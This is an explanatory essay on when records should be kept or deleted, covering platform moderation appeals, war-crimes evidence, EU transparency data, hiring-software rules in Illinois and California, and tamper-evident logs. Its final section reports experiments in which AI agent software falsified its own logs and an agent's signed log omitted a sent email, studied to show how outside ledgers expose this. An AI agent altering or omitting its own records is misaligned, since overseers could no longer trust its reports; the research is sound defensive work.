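A small business is unlikely to design its agent's logging itself and will get whatever its supplier built. Nian and colleagues propose that suppliers publish an "Auditability Card" with answers to six questions, one for each of their five conditions and one about what happens if the logs go missing. According to their sample card, Aegis has no built-in way to recover from missing logs. A business would benefit from asking for such a card before buying an agent, since a supplier can't add a field to the records of emails already sent.

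## What is lost when moderated content and its records are deleted

When a social media platform removes a post, it hides the post from other users but keeps its own copy until it deletes that too, which may happen months later. That copy may be the only one left, because the person who wrote the post may not have one. The customer in the furniture shop's case, by contrast, still had the email he was complaining about.

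Suppose a man near a front line uploads a video of soldiers beating prisoners. Software classifies it as graphic violence and removes it. He appeals, a moderator upholds the removal, and his account gets a strike, which can count towards a suspension. The platform now has a file on the case, and different people want different parts of it.

| Item | Who wants it kept | Who may want it gone |
|---|---|---|
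| The video | The man who posted it, police, a war crimes court | The prisoners and their families |
| The software's score and version | Researchers measuring errors | The poster, if the score affects how the platform treats him later |
| The rule and the reason given | The poster, anyone deciding his appeal, researchers | Hardly anyone |
| The moderator's decision and notes | The poster, auditors | The moderator, whose mistakes they record |
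| The appeal and the strike | The platform, to spot repeat offenders | The poster, if the removal was wrong |

One person can want both. A prisoner may want the video off the internet and still want a court to see it.

### Appeals decided without the post

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, users can take a moderation dispute to an independent body instead of a court. The platform has to cover the costs and engage in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the ruling. Appeals Centre Europe appears to be the largest of these bodies by published decisions. It handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. It asks the platform for the disputed post, and if the platform doesn't provide it within 30 days, it may make a "default decision" in the user's favour.

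Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) records 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026. Of these, 7,378 (72%) were defaults, issued in cases that the centre could not review. Including defaults, users won 88% of decisions. They won 59% of the 2,907 cases that the centre could review.

The centre also hears complaints about posts that a platform refused to take down. It reviewed the content in about two-thirds of its decisions on these complaints, but in only about a third of its decisions about removed posts. This is partly because the centre can open the user's link if a post is still online, but has to get a removed post from the platform.

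Suspended accounts were the worst category. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes.

The platforms may not have deleted all this material. Appeals Centre Europe reports that they sometimes said they couldn't locate a post, sent the text of the user's profile instead, or argued that the dispute fell outside the law. YouTube at first supplied nothing. Its spokesperson said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive user data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. YouTube began sending posts after the two sides agreed on how to share data.

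Poor filing is another likely cause, and a post that nobody can find is no more use to the user than a deleted one. Eder, Russo and colleagues (2026) write in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that some platforms struggle to follow a decision through their own systems. They work for User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, and for Tremau, which sells software for tracking moderation decisions, so they have an interest in this diagnosis.

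Winning by default also may not change how a platform treats the user's content. User Rights decided 66% of its cases about restricted content by default because information was missing, nearly always for the user. But across all its cases, the content's final treatment matched User Rights' view only about 13% of the time on Meta's platforms, compared with almost 90% on TikTok.

Some users who win by default probably broke the rules. Appeals Centre Europe agreed with the platform in about two-thirds of the few suspension cases it could review. If those cases were typical, most users who won by default had broken the rules. But the reviewed cases may not be typical, because a platform has more reason to look for a post when it expects to win.

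A platform needs to keep a removed post for roughly nine months, because a user has six months to bring a dispute to the centre and the DSA allows up to 90 days to decide it. If the platform deleted removed posts after 30 days, a complaint made after five weeks would fail because the post would be gone.

### Evidence of war crimes

Nine months is far too short for a war crimes investigation. The International Criminal Court's case against Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, relied on footage from Facebook. Alexa Koenig of the University of California, Berkeley, told BuzzFeed that the footage was "at the very heart" of the case.

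Human Rights Watch's *Social Media Platforms Remove War Crimes Evidence* (2020) warned that platforms were taking down violent and extremist posts in a way that kept them from investigators. The organisation accepted that platforms should remove posts that incite violence, but wanted an independent body to preserve them. Human Rights Watch checked the social media evidence cited in its reports since 2007 and found that 11% had disappeared. The Syrian Archive, a non-profit group that records evidence of atrocities in Syria, estimated that 21% of the nearly 1.75 million YouTube videos it had catalogued, or roughly 370,000, were no longer available.

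These counts are six years old, and they cover videos that disappeared from public view. They may overstate the loss, because some users will have taken down their own videos and platforms may still have had copies of others. They also miss videos that software removed as soon as they were uploaded, because nobody could catalogue them. As removal gets faster, the loss may therefore grow even as fewer of the lost videos can be counted.

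The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, has asked the company several times to preserve possible evidence of violations of international law. In a case about graphic footage, the Oversight Board (2022) urged Meta to act on an earlier recommendation to collect, preserve and share such evidence. In 2023, it reviewed Meta's decision to leave up a video of what appeared to be Azerbaijani soldiers beating and mocking Armenian prisoners. The Board agreed with the decision and asked Meta to publish a protocol for preserving such material.

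In Meta's *Mistreatment of Armenian Prisoners of War Video* (2023), the company replies that it keeps removed posts for certain periods, which leave time for appeals and often for investigators to request the posts. It was finalising a way to keep evidence of atrocities for longer, and promised the board a confidential briefing. It also said it would "look for opportunities" to tell the public more. There may be good security reasons for keeping some details confidential, but it is hard to justify withholding the retention period, because investigators who don't know it can't tell how quickly they have to act.

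### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The DSA also requires platforms to explain each restriction publicly by sending a statement of reasons to the European Commission's DSA Transparency Database. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) reports that the database listed more than 4.7 billion entries on 16 November 2026. Each entry has fields for the rule, the restriction, the dates and the use of automation, but contains no personal data or link to the post. The database therefore applies the third position on a very large scale, since anyone can study the platforms' decisions without seeing whom they affected.

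Researchers have learned a good deal from it about the platforms' record-keeping. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the 630 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own reports. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their own rules, and its two columns should in principle match.

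| Platform | Actions in the EU database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, without adverts | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Nearly all of X's entries, which cover only illegal content, also report that staff made the decision without any automation on the day the user posted the content. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible. An auditor can notice problems like these without seeing the posts.

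The database is much less useful for finding out why platforms acted. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) examined 1.58 billion entries from the months around the June 2024 European Parliament elections to see whether platforms had moderated differently. They found no significant change, but couldn't tell whether platforms hadn't changed their moderation or the database didn't show the change.

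Of eight of the largest spikes in activity examined closely, only one could be linked to the elections. In September 2024 LinkedIn removed a large number of comments about six weeks old and labelled them with a specific category for harm to elections. When TikTok suspended accounts en masse in May, its entries were too generic to show why. In more than 12,000 entries from that day, TikTok also claimed to have moderated content before it was published. On average, platforms still used the catch-all category "scope of platform service" for 41% of their decisions, compared with 43% soon after the database opened.

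The free-text fields seldom make up for vague categories. Brandes drew 25 entries from 25 platforms. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, and none of the 25 included information on how to challenge the decision or whether anyone could reproduce it from the record. One had the word "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts. This was a small and rather informal test, in which a language model graded the entries and Brandes checked the grades. The missing appeal information is also less serious than it sounds, because the law requires platforms to include it in the notice they send to the user.

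The vagueness is partly due to the law. It requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" but, as *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out, sets no benchmark, so each platform decides how much detail is enough.

More precise reasons would have helped Tessa and colleagues with the spikes, but they wouldn't show whether the decisions were right. A thousand entries might all cite the same clause on hate speech and describe the posts as attacks on a religious group. Somebody has to read the posts to find out how many were really attacks.

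A regulator could do this without publishing anything. Each entry includes an identifier from the platform, so the regulator could pick a few hundred entries at random and demand the posts behind them. This would work only if the platform still had the posts, and some platforms are slow to file entries. X's median delay between a decision and its entry was 30.9 days. If X deleted posts 30 days after removing them, more than half would be gone before their entries appeared.

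### Accuracy figures that outsiders can't check

Platforms must now state in their own reports how well their automated moderation works. Precision is the share of the software's alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that it catches. Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures for the second half of 2025, including these four.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
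|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, without adverts | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

The figures in YouTube's row are arithmetically possible, though they look absurd. If about 1.1% of the items broke the rules and the software missed nearly all of them, it would still classify about 98.9% of all items correctly. However, YouTube submitted ranges where the template asked for averages, which may partly explain the recall figure.

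Facebook's precision of 96% is respectable but still implies many mistakes. If 4% of the 172 million actions in its report were wrong, Facebook would have made about 7 million mistakes in six months, though not all of the actions were automated.

The record of appeals looks much worse for platforms. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, or about 50 million. This neither contradicts nor confirms a precision of 96%, because people mostly appeal when they think the platform made a mistake. To check that figure, an independent reviewer would need a random sample of removed posts. The reviewer would also need to know how each company defines an error, since a platform that treats every unappealed removal as correct will seem very precise.

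### Scanning private messages

Errors matter more when the software scans private messages. Some providers voluntarily scan unencrypted messages for child sexual abuse material and report what they find. To do this, they need an exemption from EU rules on the privacy of communications, and the status of that exemption has been unsettled over the past year.

In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the exemption for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse, according to its *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), and the exemption lapsed on 3 April. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that Catherine De Bolle, the head of Europol, the EU police agency, had expressed grave concern about losing material she considered crucial to investigations. The EU's member states gave final approval to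 a new temporary exemption on 23 July, and CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) describes the gap between the two exemptions.

The new exemption runs until 3 April 2028. Negotiators on a permanent law have provisionally left out end-to-end encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They have not agreed whether providers may look for new images and for grooming, in which an adult builds a child's trust to abuse them, or whether to limit scanning to specific targets a judge has approved. The next talks are due on 8 December.

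Whether the scanning is proportionate depends partly on how many innocent people it flags. As with scanning faces in a crowd, most alerts could be wrong even if the chance of a false alert on any one message is tiny. A provider can publish its totals of correct and false alerts without keeping anyone's messages if it records the outcome of each review before deleting the message.

Totals are more convincing for known images than for new ones. To check a match with a known image, a reviewer only has to see whether the two pictures are the same. With a new picture or a conversation, she may have to judge someone's age or intentions, and another reviewer might disagree. If the provider has deleted the message, nobody can check her judgement. Extending the exemption to new material and grooming would therefore increase the number of difficult decisions and the amount of private material needed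 to check them.

*Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026), from EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, asks what else large technology companies do with the messages they scan, and says there are very few safeguards. Keeping more flagged messages, even to measure errors, would add to that concern.

### Copies and flags that do harm

The strongest case for deletion concerns images that hurt the person in them. Someone abused as a child may suffer from knowing that a copy exists, however well a company guards it, and every reviewer who opens the file adds another person who has seen it. Lowering the error rate of automated screening hardly seems worth that harm. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material.

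A platform can delete a flagged image and keep only its digital fingerprint, which is enough to block new copies. This works well unless the decision to flag it was wrong. If the image was a harmless family photograph, for example, the fingerprint will keep blocking copies, and nobody can discover the mistake by looking at the original. A sensible compromise is to have a second reviewer confirm the decision before the platform deletes the image.

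Prisoners in a war video have a similar claim to privacy. Just Security's *Meta's Oversight Board Recommends Major Advance in International Accountability* notes that the Geneva Conventions protect prisoners of war from "public curiosity". This protection is a good reason to remove the video from public view or blur the faces, but a weaker reason to destroy it, since the prisoners may be the people a trial would help most.

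Flags, like images, can do harm. In 2025 a user in Romania challenged a TikTok suspension for hate speech. Appeals Centre Europe obtained the post, found that it didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and recommended that TikTok restore it and remove the strike. TikTok did so. If TikTok had deleted the post but kept the strike, nobody could have checked whether the strike was justified. Platforms should therefore remove a strike no later than they delete the post it was based on.

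A report to the police is much more serious than a strike. Someone wrongly reported for child abuse material needs the provider to keep the picture until the police have cleared him, because it is his best evidence, and then to delete both the picture and the flag.

### Who may open the preserved posts

A longer retention period for evidence of atrocities is hard to apply, because the software that removes a video as gore does not identify it as possible evidence. Meta says it takes account of requests from international courts and investigators, but they can't ask for a video they have never seen. The platform could instead keep all the violent footage it removes from a conflict zone for longer. It would then store many more pictures of injured and dead people, most of which no court will ever use.

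It is therefore important to decide who can open the files. The Oversight Board wanted Meta to set out how preservation starts and ends, who can request it, and how Meta shares material with the authorities, with safeguards for users' privacy. Meta had already disclosed extensive material to the United Nations body investigating crimes in Myanmar. It was less forthcoming about access beyond its usual procedure for government requests, citing "myriad legal, regulatory, and privacy challenges".

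Human rights groups often find the evidence first but can't make a government request. The independent archive that Human Rights Watch proposed might solve this, and it would stop a company from deciding alone which crimes deserve a longer retention period. It would also create another store of terrible images to protect. Its staff could let groups search descriptions, dates and places without seeing the footage, release a video only to a court or an official investigator, and record everyone who opened it.

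## Where legal duties to delete and to keep collide

An organisation that screens people often cannot choose freely whether to delete or keep their data. Privacy law requires it to delete personal data it no longer needs, while other laws require it to keep some of the same data so that someone can check for mistakes and discrimination. In hiring, for example, both kinds of law exist partly to protect the rejected applicant.

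### Storage limits and compulsory logs in Europe

The storage limitation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to keep data that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary" for the purpose it uses the data for. UK law has the same principle. Neither law sets a fixed period, so an employer has to choose one and be ready to defend it. One sensible choice is the time a rejected applicant has to bring a discrimination claim, plus a small margin.

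The EU's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, favors keeping records. It sets extra rules for "high-risk" systems, which include recruitment software and biometrics, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* (2026). Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically. The Act's preamble, reproduced on the documentation site Springlex, says this ability should last for the system's lifetime. That doesn't require anyone to keep every log for that long.

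Articles 19 and 26 set how long the logs must be kept. The company that supplies the system must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The organisation using the system has the same six-month minimum, as aai-institute's *Record Keeping* explains. An employer and its supplier would benefit from agreeing in their contract who holds which logs, because otherwise each may assume that the other has them.

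Neither article sets a maximum. The six months in Article 19 apply unless EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. On a narrow reading, only a rule that sets a shorter period can override the six months, and the storage limitation principle sets none. On a broad reading, an employer that no longer needs the personal data in a log must delete that data, even after two months. The wording allows both readings, but the narrow one seems better because the broad one would let a company cite privacy to get rid of an embarrassing log.

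An employer can mostly avoid the conflict between duties to delete and duties to keep by logging reference numbers instead of personal details. For example, an entry might record that version 4.2 of the software ranked application 8812 below the cut-off at 14:02, using criteria set by recruiter 17.

For now, the conflict is largely theoretical in Europe. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment software and other systems in the same group. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore go on using an unchanged hiring tool from 2026 without ever having to keep these logs. But suppliers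 update their software often, and someone will have to decide which updates count as significant.

Storage limitation already applies, so until December 2027 a European employer that is unsure whether to keep a log has a clearer legal duty to delete personal data than to keep it.

### Using race data to test for bias

An employer can't test its software for racial bias without data on applicants' race, but the GDPR normally forbids organisations from processing data on race, health, religion and a few other sensitive matters. Article 10 of the AI Act originally made an exception for suppliers of high-risk systems when they needed such data to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendments moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to suppliers and users of other AI systems.

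The conditions are strict. The employer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must replace names with codes or use similar protections, and limit and document access to the data. It can't pass the data to anyone else. It must also record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

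National Law Review (2026) reports that the EU's data protection authorities recommended in January that such processing remain strictly necessary and that its scope be clearly defined. The final text includes the phrase "strictly necessary" and specifies that the wider exception does not oblige anyone to look for bias. The exception took effect in July 2026, well before the rules on logs, so employers can start testing for bias now.

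If a test finds no bias, there is nothing to correct, so Article 4a requires deletion only when the retention period ends, and it doesn't say how long that period is. An employer should therefore set a deletion date before it collects any data. The ban on sharing could also be a problem for outside auditors, although an employer might be able to run an auditor's program on its own computers and send back only the totals.

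An employer can keep totals after deleting individual records. Suppose the software puts forward 120 of 600 white applicants (20%) and 24 of 200 Black applicants (12%). These four numbers identify nobody, so the employer can keep them indefinitely. They show that Black applicants got through at 60% of the rate of white applicants. American guidelines, which California has adopted, generally treat a ratio below 80% as a sign of adverse impact. But the totals can't show whether the cause was a badly chosen criterion or software that misread foreign dates. Finding the cause would require the individual records, with each applicant's race attached.

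### One applicant and two American states

Suppose a company headquartered in Los Angeles advertises a job at its Chicago office. A woman in Chicago applies on 1 March 2026 and records a video interview. Software transcribes it, scores her choice of words and ranks her against the other candidates. Managers in Los Angeles reject her on 1 June, and on 10 June she asks the company to delete the video.

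Under the Illinois General Assembly's *820 ILCS 42/15*, the employer has 30 days from the applicant's request to delete her video interview. It must also tell everyone who received a copy to delete it, including any backups. The section has no exception for evidence, so the employer should delete the video by 10 July 2026.

Since October 2025, California has instead required employers to keep hiring records for four years, up from two (Data Protection Report, *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements*, 2025). The period runs from the date of the record or the decision, whichever is later (*AI and Employee Data*, 2026). For this applicant, the period ends on 1 June 2030.

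The rule covers a lot of intermediate data, including the video, the transcript, the score and the rank. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) lists applications, selection criteria and "automated-decision system data", which means any data that goes into or comes out of the system. The term also includes data used to customise the system for a particular employer. Software counts even if it only helps a human decide.

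California's rule may apply even though the job is in Chicago. The regulations exclude employees outside the state only if the alleged misconduct did not happen in California or decision-makers there did not ratify it. Managers in Los Angeles made this decision, so a careful company would assume that the rule covers applicants too.

| Record | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Video interview | Delete within 30 days of her request, backups included | Keep for four years |
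| Transcript, score and rank | The deletion rule mentions only interviews and videos | Keep for four years |
| Race and ethnicity | Report figures yearly, if software alone chose who got an in-person interview | Keep for four years, as forms or statistical summaries |
| Hiring records in general | Keep for one year, or three under a 2026 proposal | Keep for four years |

The company can't follow both states' rules on the video. If it deletes the video and keeps the transcript, it breaks California's rule, and nobody can later check whether the software misheard her accent. If it keeps the video but lets only its lawyers see it, it breaks Illinois's rule. A court might have to decide which state's law prevails.

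Illinois's own rules also conflict, but that conflict is easier to resolve because the duty to delete videos comes from a statute, while the general duty to keep hiring records comes from a state agency's regulations. A statute normally outranks a regulation, especially when it deals with the exact subject. In May 2026 the agency proposed raising the general period from one year to three and requiring employers to keep their notices about AI, according to Kilpatrick's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Issues Proposed Rules on AI Notice Requirements* (2026). An earlier draft would have required employers to keep the notices for four years, according to Hinshaw's *Illinois Adopts AI-in-Employment Regulations* (2026).

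The surest way for a company to avoid the conflict over the video is to interview applicants live, without recording them. Data Protection Report suggests that, for smaller organisations, the costs of compliance and storage may outweigh the benefits of screening software. If a company gave up the software for that reason, storage limits would have changed how it hires, which might benefit applicants who dislike talking to a camera.

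### Asking for deletion creates a record

Another candidate for the same job lives in California, where privacy law gives her a right to have her data deleted. ADP TotalSource's *California's New Rules for Automated Employment Decision Systems* advises employers to respect that right and, in its next step, to keep all records of significant automated decisions for at least four years.

The privacy law resolves this conflict by letting a business refuse to delete data that it needs to meet a legal obligation. The company can tell her that it will delete her application in 2030. But California's regulations (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 7101*) then require it to keep a record of her request for at least 24 months. If it uses a log, the entry must include the date of the request, the response and the reason for any refusal. Her request therefore slightly increases the data the company holds about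 her. The record is still worth having, because without it nobody could check whether the company handles such requests properly.

The four-year rule also doubles the number of applications a thief could steal. A company with 20,000 applicants a year would have about 80,000 on file instead of 40,000. Data Protection Report expects the change to matter more for applicants than for employees, whose files companies already keep for longer. It adds that some of the data may be sensitive enough to need extra security.

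### Keeping the scores but not the race

California also requires employers to keep data on the race, sex and national origin of each applicant. They collect it on a form separate or detachable from the application, and may not use it to discriminate. This resembles the separation of records that supporters of the third position want, in which the people who check for bias can use the information but the people who choose among applicants don't see it.

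Employers may keep either the original forms or a statistical summary. The summary is better for privacy, but it can make the rest of the file less useful. After four years, a company might still have 80,000 scores but no way to tell which belonged to Black applicants. It could repeat the comparisons in its summary but not run new ones, such as checking a later suspicion that the software marked down Black women with career breaks.

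The four years for keeping the race form start when the employer receives it, but the four years for the application may start only when the employer makes a decision. If the Chicago applicant sent both on 1 March and heard back on 1 June, the company could delete the form three months before it could delete the application. Keeping both until the later date would be simple.

Illinois instead requires annual reporting. Under *820 ILCS 42/20*, an employer that relies solely on AI analysis of a video to choose whom to interview in person must report the race and ethnicity of applicants who did and did not get an interview, and of those it hired. A state department then checks the data for evidence of racial bias.

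The Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity's *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2025) states that employers reported no such data for the year to November 2024, and the department's earlier letter to legislators (2023) also reported none. Perhaps no employer in Illinois relied solely on software, or perhaps some did and ignored the law. The word "solely" makes the duty easy to escape, because an employer can have a recruiter glance at the ranking before sending out invitations. California's wording is better on this point because it covers software that merely assists a human.

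### When someone stops the deletion

A retention period can also change after the data exists. Suppose a third candidate for the Chicago job complains of discrimination under California law in February 2030. Once the company knows of the complaint, it has to preserve all relevant records, including the applications and automated-decision data of every other candidate for that job. It can delete them only when the time for suing has passed and any case has ended, including appeals. The company may therefore have to keep the Chicago woman's application for years past its expiry date because of a dispute she has never heard of.

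Keeping the data after someone complains is fair to that person, because she can't show that the software treated her worse than other candidates if the company has deleted their records. But it means that no employer can honestly promise an applicant a fixed deletion date, only one that will hold unless someone complains.

The same thing happened to ChatGPT users on a much larger scale. In 2025, an order in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI temporarily made the company preserve conversations that users had deleted. The users were not parties to the case, and many had presumably deleted conversations because they were private. But the newspaper needed evidence for its claim that ChatGPT reproduced its articles, and a conversation could contain that evidence whether or not the user wanted it deleted.

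Deletion therefore depends partly on policy, which a court can suspend. A court order usually arrives too late to preserve data that a system deletes within seconds, such as the face templates of non-matches. But if a company keeps data for 30 days, an order that arrives during that time can require the company to keep it longer.

Regulators are getting similar powers. Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office can order companies whose systems it supervises directly to retain all data and documents it considers necessary to assess whether they are complying with the AI Act. It can fine companies that disobey. The provision sets no time limit on such an order, but the AI Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act. This should reduce the risk that other authorities obtain data from an investigation into hiring software.

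### How lawyers fit the duties together

Most conflicts are easier to resolve than the one over the Chicago video. Lawyers usually start by separating the purposes for which the data is held. Once the company has filled the job, it no longer needs the application for hiring, but it still needs it to comply with the record-keeping rule. It can therefore lock the file so that only the people who handle complaints can open it. The same remedy would have suited the Dutch fraud list.

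Replacing names with codes also helps, but the GDPR still treats coded records as personal data as long as someone can reverse the codes, so storage limitation still applies. Codes protect CVs poorly, because a list of employers and dates often identifies a person without a name.

Finally, when the company creates a record, it can set an expiry date at the end of the minimum period the law requires, and have software delete the record on that date unless there is a complaint.

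Jenkins and colleagues suggest judging such arrangements by whether developers, users of the system, regulators, courts and the people affected can each answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. The woman in Chicago would be entitled to her own score and the reasons for it. An auditor would get scores and race without names. A court hearing the third candidate's case might need everything about that job and nothing about the others.

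These methods fail when the law requires destruction, as Illinois law does, because a restricted copy is still a copy. They can also fail across borders. Suppose the job and the applicant were in Dublin. The GDPR lets a company refuse to erase data it has a legal duty to keep, but only if that duty comes from EU law or the law of a member state, so a Californian regulation doesn't count. The company could argue that it needs the data to defend itself against a possible claim, but that argument gets weaker once the time for bringing a claim has passed.

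California's rule on race data applies "unless otherwise prohibited by law", which might allow an employer to follow European rules instead. The state's rule on applications and automated-decision data has no such exception.

The two systems also give employers opposite incentives on testing. In California, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to an employer's defense against a discrimination claim, as are the quality of the tests, how recent they were, and what the employer did about the results. Employers there have good reason to keep their test data for as long as anyone might question the tests. Under Article 4a, an employer in the EU has to delete the sensitive part of the data once it has corrected the bias. It can keep the totals and a description of the method, but an opponent could fairly object that nobody can repeat the calculation.

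### Minimum periods without maximums

The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) describes four years as "a minimum". The AI Act's six months and the 24 months for privacy requests are also minimums, and California's law on AI-written police reports requires the first draft to be kept for as long as the official report. None of these provisions sets a deadline for deleting the data.

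In Europe, storage limitation is supposed to set the missing maximum retention period. But "no longer than is necessary" is vague, while "at least six months" is precise, so a cautious manager will worry more about deleting too early than about keeping too long. Deleting a log a day early is an obvious breach, but keeping it for three years instead of one will be treated as a breach only if a regulator looks at it and disagrees about what was necessary.

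Legislators could set a minimum and a maximum retention period in the same rule. For example, California could require employers to keep hiring records for four years and delete them within the following 60 days, unless a complaint was pending. Employers and applicants would then know when the records were due to be deleted. Illinois already sets a firm deadline for deleting videos, although its rule would work better with an exception for evidence in an open case.

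## Whether cryptography and secure hardware allow audit without disclosure

When one law requires a company to delete an applicant's video and another requires it to keep the video, the choice would be easier if an auditor could check the software's work without it. Several techniques make this partly possible. They differ in what an auditor can establish, what stays hidden from her, and what she still has to trust.

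| Technique | What an auditor can establish | What stays hidden | What she still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain, a log in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before | Nobody has changed the entries since an outsider last copied the latest fingerprint | Nothing by itself | Whoever wrote the entries |
| Destroying the key to encrypted content | The entry existed and the log is intact | The content | That nobody kept the key or a readable copy |
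| Publishing counts with random noise | Roughly how often something happened | Whether any one person is in the data | Whoever did the counting |
| Confidential computing, which runs a program in a sealed part of a processor | Which program ran | The data, even from the machine's owner | The chip maker, and everything outside the sealed part |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated calculation gave a stated result | The data, the rule or both | That the data going in was genuine |

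### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Here is a police log of number-plate searches as a hash chain, with invented four-character fingerprints (real ones usually have 64).

| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of the entry before | Its own fingerprint |
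|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:10, officer 12 searched for plate A | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:25, officer 31 searched for plate B | 7c1e | b04a |
| 3 | 09:40, officer 12 searched for plate C | b04a | 3f92 |

Suppose officer 31 was looking up his former partner, and he edits entry 2 to name officer 12 instead. The fingerprint of entry 2 changes from b04a to, say, 51d8. Entry 3 still contains b04a, so anyone who recalculates the chain can see that the two entries no longer match. If he deletes entry 2, entry 3 now follows entry 1, whose fingerprint is 7c1e, not b04a.

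He could hide the edit by writing 51d8 into entry 3, but that changes entry 3's own fingerprint, so he would have to rewrite every later entry too. Someone who controls the whole log can do this and leave no sign of the edit in it. A copy of 3f92 kept somewhere he can't reach would expose him. A watchdog could hold that copy without seeing any of the searches. Such copies would have helped the reader who noticed entries changing in Flock's public logs, because they would have made any later change provable.

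In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with an artificial log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. A chain alone, in which each entry contains the previous entry's fingerprint, exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its fingerprint. Fingerprinting the entries in batches caught those changes too. When there were two internally consistent versions of the log, only fingerprints published outside the system exposed the fake.

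This kind of protection is fast and inexpensive. The full system took about 48 millionths of a second per entry, and publishing a fingerprint for every 100 entries on a low-cost blockchain would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 entries. Entries added since the last published fingerprint can still be rewritten. At one entry a second, that is up to 100 seconds of activity.

The larger weakness is that an entry can be false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software that runs an AI agent falsify its own record in 28 runs. In 14 it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it invented a sentence. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check. They also compared records with a second ledger, kept outside the agent's software, that recorded the exchanges between the software and the model. In one set of runs, this comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations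 and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's log lists four. The signed log still passes every check, and the fourth email doesn't prove that the agent broke the rule, since a person may have sent it from the same account. One confirmed violation would disprove the firm's claim, but an auditor needs an independent record that would have caught any violation to support it.

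A second record also duplicates people's data. Zhao recommends that it contain only the fields the auditor needs. For the firm's emails, these might be the time, the recipient and a fingerprint of the attachment.

### Deleting content without breaking the chain

The police can delete a plate without breaking a hash chain if the plate was left out of the chain from the beginning. Otherwise, if they erase plate B from entry 2 because its retention period is over, the fingerprints stop matching, just as they would after fraud.

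A hash hides only what an outsider can't guess, so replacing the plate with its hash isn't enough. As with the unkeyed codes in Flock's logs, a computer could try every possible plate until one matched, which would take at most 78 seconds at a billion guesses a second. At the same rate, hashing the name of every adult in Britain would take less than a tenth of a second.

The system should therefore add something unguessable, and the whole procedure could work like this:

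1. When an officer searches for a plate, the system picks a long random number and hashes the plate and the number together. The result, called a commitment, goes into the chain.
2. The system encrypts the plate and the random number with a key made for this entry alone, and stores them outside the chain.
3. Until the retention period ends, an approved auditor can use the key to read the plate and confirm that it matches the commitment.
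4. At the end of the period, the system destroys the key and adds an entry to the chain recording that it did so.

The chain can still be verified afterwards because the commitment is unchanged. Guessing plates no longer works, since each guess would also need the right random number. Destroying a key is also easier than finding every copy of a file. It makes all the encrypted copies in backups or with suppliers unreadable at once, provided the key itself was never backed up.

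Some recent systems for AI agents work roughly this way. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that keeps every row, clears the encrypted content of old ones, and records each clearance in the chain. *Mandato* (2026) minimises data by storing commitments to sensitive values instead of the values themselves, and has an outside service timestamp the log at intervals.

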